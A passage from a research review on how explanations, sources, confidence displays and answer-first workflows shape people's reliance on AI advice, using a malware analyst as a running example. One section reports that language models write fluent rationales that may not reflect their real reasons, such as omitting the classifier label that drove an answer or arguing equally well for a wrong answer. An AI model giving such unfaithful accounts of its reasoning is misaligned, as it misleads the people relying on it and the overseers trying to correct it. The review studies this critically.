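| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Rationale | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Rationale and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw an answer with no explanation agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot. Adding a rationale raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, although the 4.6-point rise for wrong answers could be chance on its own. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10 points, which is the pattern designers hope for. Showing a rationale as well as sources removed most of that reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

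People clicked a source on only about 28% of the questions that came with sources and no rationale. If sources affected only the people who clicked, those people's agreement with wrong answers must have fallen to about 42%. That is believable because the linked pages were real, relevant and tended to be accurate, so they would often have contradicted the wrong answer. Checking sources would not help in this way if the sources themselves had caused the system's error, as with the outdated March report behind the two alerts.

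Rationales also made participants less likely to ask follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong, participants wrote a follow-up question 65.3% of the time if they saw only the answer, compared with 27.6% if it came with a rationale.

Three of the twelve rationales for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported a yes answer to the question about Brazil with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. Participants followed these answers less than wrong answers with a consistent rationale or with none. The contradictions arose by accident on three questions, so something else about those questions could explain the difference. The analyst might similarly see a file described as unsigned in the rationale beside a panel that shows a valid signature. She should take that as a warning, but she can't depend on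 getting one, since the other nine rationales had no contradiction.

### Explaining the system's doubt

A rationale could also explain why the system is unsure, which might make people more careful without requiring them to spot a contradiction themselves. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fact-checking. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that participants could click to open. They then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and the third read no reasons.

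| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| No reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The differences in how often the groups used the verdict could easily be chance, and the groups didn't differ in confidence in their decisions or trust in the system. The experiment had only enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a difference of a few points. Participants liked both kinds of reasons and rated them more helpful than the bare verdict.

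One example shows why explanations of uncertainty are hard to use. The claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as was used to build it. The AI judged this false, with only 31% certainty. The reasons for the verdict were easy to follow, because the claim misrepresented a quotation that originally stated that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The explanation of the uncertainty listed a headline that denied the claim, which raised the AI's certainty, and two phrases from the same document that matched the claim's wording, which lowered it. The AI apparently became less certain because the document repeated the claim's words when denying it.

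A careful reader could infer from this text that the doubt was unfounded and that the system interprets evidence badly, but only after several steps of reasoning. One participant who received such explanations called some of them "very contradictory and confusing".

All three groups used the verdict about twice as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the evidence, which participants named as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other basis. Only three participants opened none of it. Access to the evidence could explain why the rationales caused no detectable over-reliance here, but every group had it, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. Participants could also choose more research without penalty, whereas further research takes an analyst time.

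In early trials, the researchers asked people only whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People read the evidence and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw their attention to the AI. Sandia's incident responders similarly looked at the file and left the explanation closed.

The researchers left source names out of the evidence so that familiar names wouldn't influence people. Participants complained about this, and some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. One sided with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the documents didn't show where the numbers came from.

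### Whether a rationale gives the real reasons

A rationale can be true about the file and persuasive to the reader but wrong about why the model gave its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the fact-checking experiment, distinguishes three qualities. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, plausible if it makes sense to people, and useful if it helps them achieve their aim. According to the thesis, an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may give people unjustified confidence and conceal the model's faults.

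Suppose a language model reads the ticket for the installer, which includes the malware classifier's label, and writes that the file is malicious because it is packed and injects code. An engineer could test whether those were the reasons by deleting the label from the ticket and asking again. If the model now calls the file harmless, the label determined its first answer, even though the rationale didn't mention it. An analyst who read that rationale would have thought the model had examined the code and independently confirmed the classifier's result, when it had only repeated it.

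In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each question was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a fluent, plausible rationale each time. Participants who saw these rationales without sources rated them about equally good as justifications, at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. If a model can produce equally good arguments for both answers, a good argument for one of them is weak evidence that that answer is correct.

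Displays of feature contributions can also misrepresent how a recommendation was produced. In Spillner and colleagues' first round, participants saw colours that supposedly explained a model's recommendations, but the researchers had chosen the recommendations themselves. Participants couldn't tell this from the display, so their reactions to an explanation can't show that it is faithful.

One remedy is to measure what influenced the model before writing the explanation. Warren and colleagues explained uncertainty this way. Their method identifies the matching and conflicting passages that influence the model's certainty, then instructs the model to describe the effect of those passages. This ties the text to a measurement, but the model still writes the sentences, and the researchers had to edit some that didn't cover the passages properly. The result is also hard to check. The thesis includes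 a framework for testing whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable when a model writes out its reasoning step by step.

How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on the reader's job. An unfaithful rationale can still help an analyst sorting alerts if it leads her to a fact she can check in the build log, because the log is enough to decide the case however the model reached its answer. But invented reasons would mislead a maintainer who wants to correct the model, or an auditor who wants to know whether it used a forbidden factor.

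### Whether any ranking holds across tasks

The table lists the main comparisons. For fact-checking and factual questions, the last two columns show the change in percentage points compared with an answer or verdict alone.

| Format | Task | Participants | When advice was right | When advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution as text, no AI experience | Student dropout | 283 lay people across all displays | 76.7% switched to it | 73.3% switched to it |
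| Attribution as text, AI experience | Student dropout | Same experiment | 51.1% switched | 36.9% switched |
| Attribution as bars, AI experience | Student dropout | Same experiment | 53.0% switched | 59.0% switched |
| Attribution, examples or rule | Loans | 288 lay people across all groups | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Counterfactual | Loans | Same experiment | Little change | Possibly better decisions |
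| Confidence with optional rationale | Security alerts | 12 analysts, 12 students | Not reported | Not reported |
| Longer rationale | Exam and trivia questions | 179 lay people | More belief in the answer | More belief in the answer |
| Rationale | Factual questions | 308 lay people | +11.0 | +4.6 |
| Sources | Factual questions | Same experiment | +6.2 | −10.0 |
| Reasons for the verdict | Fact-checking | 208 lay people across all groups | +3.3, within chance | +4.0, within chance |
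| Reasons for the uncertainty | Fact-checking | Same experiment | −1.4, within chance | −3.4, within chance |

No ranking of formats holds across these tasks. Text worked better than bars for people who knew something about AI, but it persuaded people who didn't almost as much when the system was wrong as when it was right. Similar examples appeared to help in one older experiment and to hurt in another. Counterfactuals have the strongest support, with a promising result on loans and a good one on security alerts. However, their average effect in Haag's meta-analysis was slightly below zero, and the security experiment can't show whether they helped people reject wrong advice.

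How an explanation looks seems to matter less than what it lets people check. Links to accurate pages clearly raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Participants who could open documents with one click used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, whatever else they read. Both results come from lay people working on factual questions whose answers had already been published.

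## What explanations do to people's confidence in their own judgement

An analyst who can open a build log or a source document still has to decide whether to do so, and her decision depends partly on how sure she already is. When she disagrees with a recommendation, she weighs her confidence in her own answer against her confidence in the system. If either is too high or too low, she may follow the wrong answer. An explanation could change both.

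Suppose two analysts each judge the same 200 files as malicious or clean, and each is right on 70% of them. A classifier is right on 80% of the first 100 files and 60% of the rest, its stated confidence matches these rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Both analysts follow the sensible rule of choosing the answer with the higher confidence, whether it is their own or the classifier's. But the first feels 90% sure of every answer, so she always keeps her own, while the second feels only 55% sure, so she always uses the classifier's. The table adds a third analyst, equally accurate, who feels 70% sure.

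| Analyst | Confidence in own answers | Wrongly kept her own answer | Wrongly gave way | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% | 42 files | 0 files | 70% |
| Underconfident | 55% | 0 files | 42 files | 70% |
| Well calibrated | 70% | 18 files | 14 files | 75% |

The first two make opposite mistakes and gain nothing from the classifier. The third defers to the classifier on the first 100 files and keeps her own answers on the rest, which is the best policy available to her. If the classifier reported 80% confidence on all 200 files, she would always defer to it, and her accuracy would fall to 70%. If an explanation made her feel 85% sure of her own answers, she would never defer, and her accuracy would also fall to 70%.

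### More confidence, no more accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the confidence of 27 master's students in science and technology before they saw an AI's answer, after they saw it, and again after they saw an explanation. Each student solved up to 16 puzzles by choosing which of eight candidates filled the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one block of puzzles, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied an answer and then a rationale. In the other, a neural network built for such puzzles supplied an answer and then a heat map of the image regions that had most affected its score. The researchers told students that the AI was right about 76% of the time and paid them for each correct answer.

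| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved students' accuracy but not their confidence. Their confidence rose after they saw the explanation (p = 0.010), with no further gain in accuracy. By then, a student may have adopted the AI's answer, so the last rating measures confidence in the decision, whether it came from the student or the AI. The study also had no group that took a third look without an explanation, so some of the rise may have come from extra time to think.

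The explanations didn't help students tell good advice from bad. The paper's percentages imply that a student and the AI disagreed in 206 cases, and that the AI was right in 108 of them. In those 108 cases, students had the right answer 70 times after seeing the AI's answer and 67 times after seeing the explanation. In the 98 cases where the AI was wrong, they had the right answer 33 times at both stages.

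In these disputes, students who were more confident at first were less likely to adopt the AI's answer. They adopted it 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time when it was 5. Each extra point of confidence went with 42% lower odds of adopting it (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.75). For a student with an even chance of switching, one more point would lower that chance to about 37%. The analysis controlled for whether the student and the AI were right, so the pattern isn't just students standing by correct answers. But the researchers ran it after the fact and could not assign confidence at random, so a trait such as stubbornness might lead students both to report high confidence and to ignore advice.

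These two results suggest that explanations could reduce later reliance by raising students' confidence. If the 0.2-point rise in confidence carried over to a student's first answer on the next puzzle, it would cut the odds of switching by about 10%, lowering a 50% chance to 47%. That is a small change, and the study didn't test whether the confidence carried over.

In their second study, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten hard puzzles each. Students working alone got 24.6% right. The other four groups had help from an AI that was right on six of the ten, and they scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Their scores did not differ reliably whether the AI gave its answer alone or with a rationale, a heat map or the probability of each option. Students with rationales recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those with probabilities, but this difference could be due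 to chance (p = 0.055).

In a third study, which gave a very different result, eighty students answered ten verbal reasoning questions from the law-school admission test, again with an AI that was right on six.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Rationale by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
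| Rationale by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's rationales helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and their accuracy exceeded the AI's own 60%. One reason may be that ChatGPT-5 had commented on each of the four options, so students could compare the arguments for all of them. However, each group had only 20 students, and the paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one of the two is probably an error. Neither of the later studies reports self-confidence, so they can't show whether rationales that improve people's reasoning also make them better judges of their own answers.

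### People who overrate themselves

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju asked 249 people to answer similar questions in two batches of six, with an AI that was right on four in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly. The table groups participants by their estimates for the first batch. As defined in the first section, RAIR is how often people took up right advice when they were wrong, and RSR is how often they kept right answers when the advice was wrong.

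| Estimate of own score | Accuracy | Switched after a disagreement | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% | 67% |
| Correct | 61% | 53% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% | 27% |

People who overrated themselves switched less often and missed most of the corrections the AI offered. The researchers interpret this as under-reliance caused by overconfidence, which would fit the overconfident analyst in the first table.

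Part of this result, however, comes from how participants were grouped. They estimated their scores after receiving the AI's advice, and their actual scores also reflected that advice. Suppose two people both guess that they got four questions right. One took good advice and got five, so she counts as underrating herself, while the other rejected it and got three, so he counts as overrating himself. Because rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, it helps put him in the third row even if his self-confidence had nothing to do with the rejection.

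Between the batches, about half of the participants took a tutorial in which they answered four more questions, learned the right answers, and read why any wrong choice was wrong. Among the 87 whose first estimates had been off, the average error in estimating their own score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy then rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overrated themselves, though this could be chance. Those who had underrated themselves became less accurate, falling from 73% to 55%, and their RSR dropped from 72% to 30%.

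He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have made modest people overconfident, or less willing to rely on an AI they had seen make mistakes. A simpler explanation is that people selected for an unusually good or bad first score tend to score closer to average the next time. Both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%. Across all participants, those who took the tutorial were no more accurate on the second batch than those who didn't.

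Half of the participants also saw explanations, which highlighted the five passages that most influenced the AI. The highlighting had no detectable effect on reliance, and it didn't make the tutorial better at correcting people's estimates of their scores.

### Three ways to calibrate self-confidence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to correct self-confidence case by case. Their participants predicted from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and stated their confidence in each prediction. In a first study of 94 people, those whose confidence was less well calibrated tended both to over-rely on the advice more (correlation 0.34) and to under-rely on it more (0.40). Both measures of reliance left out people's answers before they saw the advice, so poor skill at the task could explain some of both correlations.

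A second study compared three methods of calibration with no calibration at all. Its 241 participants worked without AI.

| Method | What people did | Effect on calibration | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Named features that favoured the other answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Better | More mental effort |
| Betting | Staked up to 10 coins on their answer | No reliable change | Needs a suitable incentive |
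| Feedback | Made 20 practice predictions, learning after each whether they were right and whether they had been too sure or not sure enough, then saw a chart of confidence against accuracy | Better | Needs time and cases with known answers |

Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins may have been worth too little to motivate people. The rules of the bet offer another reason. A person who stakes b coins wins b if she is right and loses b if she is wrong, so with a probability p of being right she expects to gain

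b × p − b × (1 − p) = b × (2p − 1)

This grows with b whenever p is above one half, so someone who is 55% sure should stake all 10 coins, like someone who is 95% sure, and has no reason to work out which she is. A penalty proportional to the squared gap between her stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) would give her a reason, because stating p honestly would minimise her expected loss.

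People who received no calibration rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than did people who considered the opposite answer or received feedback, although it was less accurate. An organisation therefore can't find out who needs calibration by asking people whether their confidence is appropriate.

The third study used the feedback method with an AI that displayed its confidence. When people disagreed with the AI, the 57 who had received feedback went with whichever of the two was more confident more often than the 60 who hadn't. In that sense, calibration made their reliance more rational. Their under-reliance fell, their over-reliance didn't change reliably, and their final accuracy exceeded the AI's 75%.

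But 78% of the answers they gave before seeing any advice were already correct, and the AI's advice didn't improve on them significantly. They had evidently learned something about incomes, as well as about their own judgement, from the 20 practice cases. The two groups did not differ reliably on a stricter measure, the share of disagreements that ended in a correct decision. The study gives stronger evidence for practice with feedback improving people's accuracy than for calibrated self-confidence improving their use of advice.

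But when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right, people who had received calibration feedback made more errors than those who hadn't. In the case of the company's installer, an analyst who is rightly 80% sure that the file is harmless would defer to a score of 0.91 if they followed the rule of trusting the more confident party. Ma and colleagues therefore advise designers to calibrate the system's confidence first.

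### Confidence that spreads from the system

Self-confidence may also change simply because people see how confident the system is. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people each make 120 income predictions, first 40 alone, then 40 alongside an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated an average confidence of 80.4%, while the participants were right about 64% of the time. Half of the participants learned after every case whether they had been correct.

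During the second stage, people's confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's, and it stayed closer to the AI's in the third stage, after the AI was removed. Their accuracy didn't change. The shift was unhelpful for most of them, because 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and 72% confident becomes worse calibrated if her confidence rises to 76%. The shift helped the 25 people who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, because it lowered their confidence. Before the AI was introduced, more accurate people were slightly more confident (correlation 0.17), but this link was no longer detectable afterwards (0.03).

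When the AI acted as an adviser, people with worse calibrated self-confidence followed less of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. Li and colleagues think the AI's confidence had made these people surer of themselves, so they listened to it less.

Correctness feedback weakened the drift. Among people who received it, the gap between their confidence and the AI's in the last stage no longer differed reliably from the gap at the start. Without feedback, the change persisted. The difference between the groups was small, but the researchers assigned feedback at random, so it is fairly good evidence that feedback gives some protection against the drift.

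The drift is less certain, because every participant saw the AI's confidence and some might have grown surer after 80 cases anyway. The AI also gave only a percentage, with no reasons. A confidently worded rationale might affect self-confidence similarly, but this experiment didn't test one.

### Better work and worse self-knowledge

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) combines several of these studies into a broader argument, which he calls "metacognitive decoupling" (metacognition is a person's monitoring of their own thinking). He argues that people working without AI can roughly judge their ability from the quality of their work. AI improves their work faster than their understanding, so people who keep judging themselves by it will overrate what they know. The paper synthesizes other people's research and contains no new data.

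Koch's main evidence comes from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), in which 246 people solved 20 law-school admission problems with AI. According to Koch, they scored about 3 points above a baseline for people without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. For example, someone who would have solved 10 problems alone might solve 13 with AI and believe she had solved 17. The weakest performers normally overrate themselves most, but with AI this pattern flattened or disappeared. The comparison is between people with and without AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

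Koch's evidence about understanding comes from a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Compared with other students, those who practised with a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later test without the tutor. A second version of the tutor, designed to protect learning, largely avoided this loss.

Newer data count against any general claim that AI help makes people overrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and on average they underestimated them in all five conditions. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions, and those who had used AI without any other intervention did so by 0.53, but the differences between conditions could be due to chance. Confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well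 in each condition. These participants were predicting a test score, whereas those in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues were rating work they had done with AI, so both results could be correct.

People may also misjudge how much of the work was theirs. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use AI on 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On easy tasks, the expected rate was 20% and the actual rate was 38%. An analyst who underestimates how often she follows the system could mistake its successes for her own, although the study didn't measure that.

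Koch also cites research by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's judgement of their own abilities, and their decisions about what to delegate, by making the differences between their reasoning and the model's easy to see. He predicts that merely fluent explanations will raise confidence more than calibration, while explanations that reveal such differences will improve calibration. The malware analyst might learn more about her own judgement from being told that the classifier gave weight to the missing signature and she didn't than from reading another paragraph about packed files.

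### What analysts can learn from their own record

There is much less evidence from working professionals. The three fraud analysts described earlier felt sure more often with real explanations, but their decisions were no better, much like the students with their puzzles. Ma and colleagues cite research by Miller and colleagues that found no consistent correlation between clinicians' confidence and the accuracy of their decisions. Koch also describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. Self-confidence might therefore lead professionals to check advice more carefully as well as to resist it, though the survey relies on self-reports.

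Lay experiments can show that confidence shifts in response to things unrelated to a person's accuracy, such as a percentage on a screen, and there is no strong reason to think experts are immune. But the experiments can't show how far an analyst's confidence would shift or whether the change would improve her calibration. The effect on calibration depends on whether she starts out overconfident or underconfident, and an expert may have better grounds than a student for knowing which cases she gets right. The experiments also used income predictions, which carry little risk.

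The largest difference may be in feedback. In the experiments by Ma and by Li, participants who received feedback learned the truth about every case, whereas an analyst usually learns it only about the alerts that somebody investigates. Suppose an analyst handles 100 alerts. She escalates 10, of which eight are real attacks, and closes 90, of which nine are real attacks but only one ever comes to light. She was right on 89 alerts, but her visible record contains only three mistakes, so she appears to have been right on 97. A calibration chart drawn from that record would make her overconfident, especially in her decisions to close alerts, where eight of her nine mistakes stay hidden.

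An organisation could correct this by reinvestigating a random sample of closed alerts. A colleague who rechecked 30 of the 90 would find three attacks on average, which suggests about nine in all. The analyst would then have a fair estimate of how often she is wrong when she closes an alert.

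## When the explanation is shown and how much work it asks for

An analyst may know how often she is wrong, but the design of her tool affects whether she uses that knowledge when reviewing an alert. The tool can show the same score and the same three features as soon as she opens the alert, after she has made her own judgment, or only if she clicks. The table applies the main options to the company's installer.

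| Design choice | What the analyst experiences |
|---|---|
| Advice at once | The score of 0.91 and its explanation appear beside the file |
| Advice after a first judgement | She records "malicious" or "clean", then sees the score and may change her answer |
| Advice or explanation on request | It stays hidden until she clicks |
| Delay | The score appears after 30 seconds |
| Question | Before deciding, she has to state what the recommendation assumes |
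| Evidence without a verdict | She sees the file's features and any matching build records, but no score or label |
| Detail matched to role | She sees a short summary, while a threat hunter also sees the SHAP values |

Several of these designs make it slightly harder to agree with a recommendation, in the hope that people will think first. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function. The term comes from medicine, where it covers anything that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis.

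### Thinking before agreeing

The best-known test is an earlier one by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely weigh each explanation and instead act on a general impression of the system's competence. They asked 199 online participants to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

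Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a confidence figure. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then revise. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing (click, wait or answer first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
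| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think first cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, and accuracy on those cases rose from 8% to 27%, which alone would have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, which implies that average accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67% when the AI was right. People who had to think first apparently rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice.

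The results for participants without AI give a rough idea of what withholding the verdict would do. These participants did far better than anyone else on the cases the AI got wrong, but worse overall. Showing the evidence without a verdict might keep more of the AI's benefit, since the evidence could still help. The university security analysts who kept the companion's evidence and deleted its recommendation had already seen that recommendation, so we can't tell from their tickets how they would have decided without it.

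Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, higher trust and liking were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong, so the design that lets the most errors through could easily score best in a satisfaction survey. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, and the experiment can't show which is best.

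### An opposite result in 2026

Evidence from March 2026 counts against asking people to answer before they see the AI's prediction as a general remedy. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to predict which of 15 university students would drop out, the same task the team used in its earlier experiment on colours, bars and text. A simulated AI was right about 11 of the 15. The 152 people in the one-step workflow saw its prediction immediately. The 146 in the two-step workflow answered first, then saw the prediction and decided again. About half of each group also saw the three features that best supported the prediction.

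The two-step workflow increased over-reliance (p = 0.001). Its coefficient of 0.46, read in the usual way as a change in log-odds, means the workflow multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. If 40% of people would accept a wrong prediction in the one-step workflow, about 51% would in the two-step workflow. The estimate comes from only four wrong predictions, but the researchers assigned the workflows at random and the analysis accounted for differences between cases.

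Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a first answer were more open to the AI's view afterwards. The kind of mistake the AI makes may also matter. In the meal experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who had studied the picture could see that the bread was missing. In the dropout experiment, the researchers chose at random which students the AI would get wrong, so a first look at the data revealed no flaw in its reasoning. Similarly, an analyst's first judgement is more likely to protect her from the AI's mistakes if she checks the build log to form it.

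Earlier studies that Spillner and colleagues cite favoured two steps, in which people answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had to answer first, which is an improvement only if the AI is wrong often enough. Green and Chen (2019) found that people performed better with two steps than with one step and an explanation.

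The workflow also changed what explanations did to trust, which participants reported on a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5.

| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

People reported lower trust with explanations when the prediction appeared immediately, but higher trust with explanations when they had answered first. Spillner and colleagues conclude that the effects of explanations on trust do not carry over from one workflow to another. The differences in reported trust are small, and the whole statistical model explained only 8% of the variation. They found no sign that explanations affected over-reliance differently in the two workflows, although an experiment of this size could have missed a modest difference.

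### What this means for measuring switching

To count how often people switch to a system's answer, researchers must first ask for their own. Otherwise, they can measure how often final decisions match the system's, but that combines cases where people already agreed with cases where they switched. Suppose Anna and Beth each end up agreeing with the malware classifier on 80 of 100 files. Anna agreed with it on 70 from the start and switched on 10 of the other 30. Beth agreed on 50 and switched on 30 of the other 50. Anna switched in 33% of the cases where she first disagreed and Beth in 60%, but an experiment that showed the classifier's score immediately would record 80% agreement for both.

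Asking for a first answer distinguishes Anna from Beth, but the 2026 result suggests that it may also change how they respond. RAIR and RSR, the two shares defined in the first section, therefore describe people who have already committed to an answer. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for a first decision, whereas a security tool normally shows its score straight away. Comparing two explanations within such an experiment is still fair, because everyone answered first. But the better explanation may not be better in a tool that shows its score straight away, and people may not follow the recommendation equally often there.

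A researcher could add a one-step group to a two-step study and compare the groups on measures available in both workflows, such as final accuracy and the share of wrong recommendations accepted. Spillner and colleagues recommend using two steps to learn how people's judgement complements the system, then testing the design in the workflow where people will use it.

### Questions, charts and confidence figures

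*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six ways of getting people to engage with advice. Its 108 participants each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then with one of the six mechanisms. The mechanisms were a text explanation, a highlighted image, confidence figures, a request to state their own confidence and guess the AI's, reflective questions written by the AI, and a chart of their past performance beside the AI's.

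Committing to an answer gave people limited protection against wrong AI advice, even before the mechanisms appeared. They gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned the right answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%), and when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the correction in 200 of 481 (42%).

The results for individual mechanisms are harder to use because the paper reports them inconsistently. Confidence figures improved accuracy in both the abstract and the detailed results, but the abstract also lists text explanations and performance charts as improving it, while the detailed results list highlighted images. The table shows a significant fall in trust for the performance chart, but the discussion reports that fall for the AI's questions. Those questions did not reliably improve accuracy, and participants rated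 them as less easy and useful than text explanations (3.85 against 5.44). With only 18 people per mechanism, the experiment could have missed small or moderate effects.

How much a question helps may depend on its content. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) examined AI systems that plan a document before writing it. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. One group had to pick a step and identify the AI's assumptions behind it. Another had to name the most critical step and imagine what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group answered neither.

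Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not add to mental workload, but participants thought the question about a failed step helped them more. Combining the questions did not seem to help and may have done harm.

Drafted security reports could include a question of this kind. Suppose a language model's plan is to look up an internet address in two reputation services and call the traffic malicious if both list it. An analyst who has to name an assumption behind the plan might write that the services have separate sources, or that their listings are up to date. Either answer could lead her to the outdated March report behind the two alerts described earlier. But writing tasks are quite different from alert triage, and someone would have to test whether analysts still answered thoughtfully after fifty such questions.

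### People who enjoy effortful thinking

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys demanding thought. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split their participants into two halves.

| When the AI was wrong | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Lower need for cognition: followed it | 50% | 37% |
| Higher need for cognition: followed it | 77% | 57% |
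| Lower need for cognition: chose correctly | 9% | 26% |
| Higher need for cognition: chose correctly | 8% | 29% |

They concluded that forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy thinking. The fall in over-reliance was statistically significant only in the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more, and only that half got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. But a significant result in only one half doesn't establish that the effects differed, and both halves improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient. The half who enjoyed thinking more also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than advice shown immediately, while the other half showed no such dislike.

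Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, found a different pattern for explanations when they reanalysed decisions by 242 people from two experiments, one on job applicants and the other the loan experiment described earlier. Some participants had seen feature attributions, which the paper calls local explanations, and the rest had seen rules or summaries of how the model generally behaves. When the AI was right, local explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 46%.

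When the AI was wrong and showed low confidence, local explanations reduced over-reliance among people with a lower need for cognition and increased it among those with a higher one. In the paper's text, the rate falls from 28% to 11% in the lower group and rises from 17% to 24% in the higher group. The regression table implies much higher rates for the hiring task, falling from about 81% to 62% in the lower group and rising from about 67% to 80% in the higher group. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than the rates themselves, but even the direction is based on just 133 decisions (p = 0.041). Taken alone, the reduction in the lower group could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

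Cau and Spano think that concrete reasons may keep less analytical people from blindly copying the AI, while more analytical people may use the same reasons to justify its answer. This could be consistent with the meal experiment, where extra thought helped because the picture contained evidence of the AI's mistake. If an explanation contains no such evidence, thinking harder about it may only make the answer seem better supported. Both papers suggest adapting designs to the person, but the evidence is too limited for a security team to use a personality questionnaire to decide who sees an explanation.

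### Fifty cases in a row

In many experiments, people judge dozens of cases in one sitting, and boredom might cause some of the over-reliance reported. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023). They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. The AI's prediction was wrong for one biography in every block of five. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did them in ten short sessions at least an hour apart.

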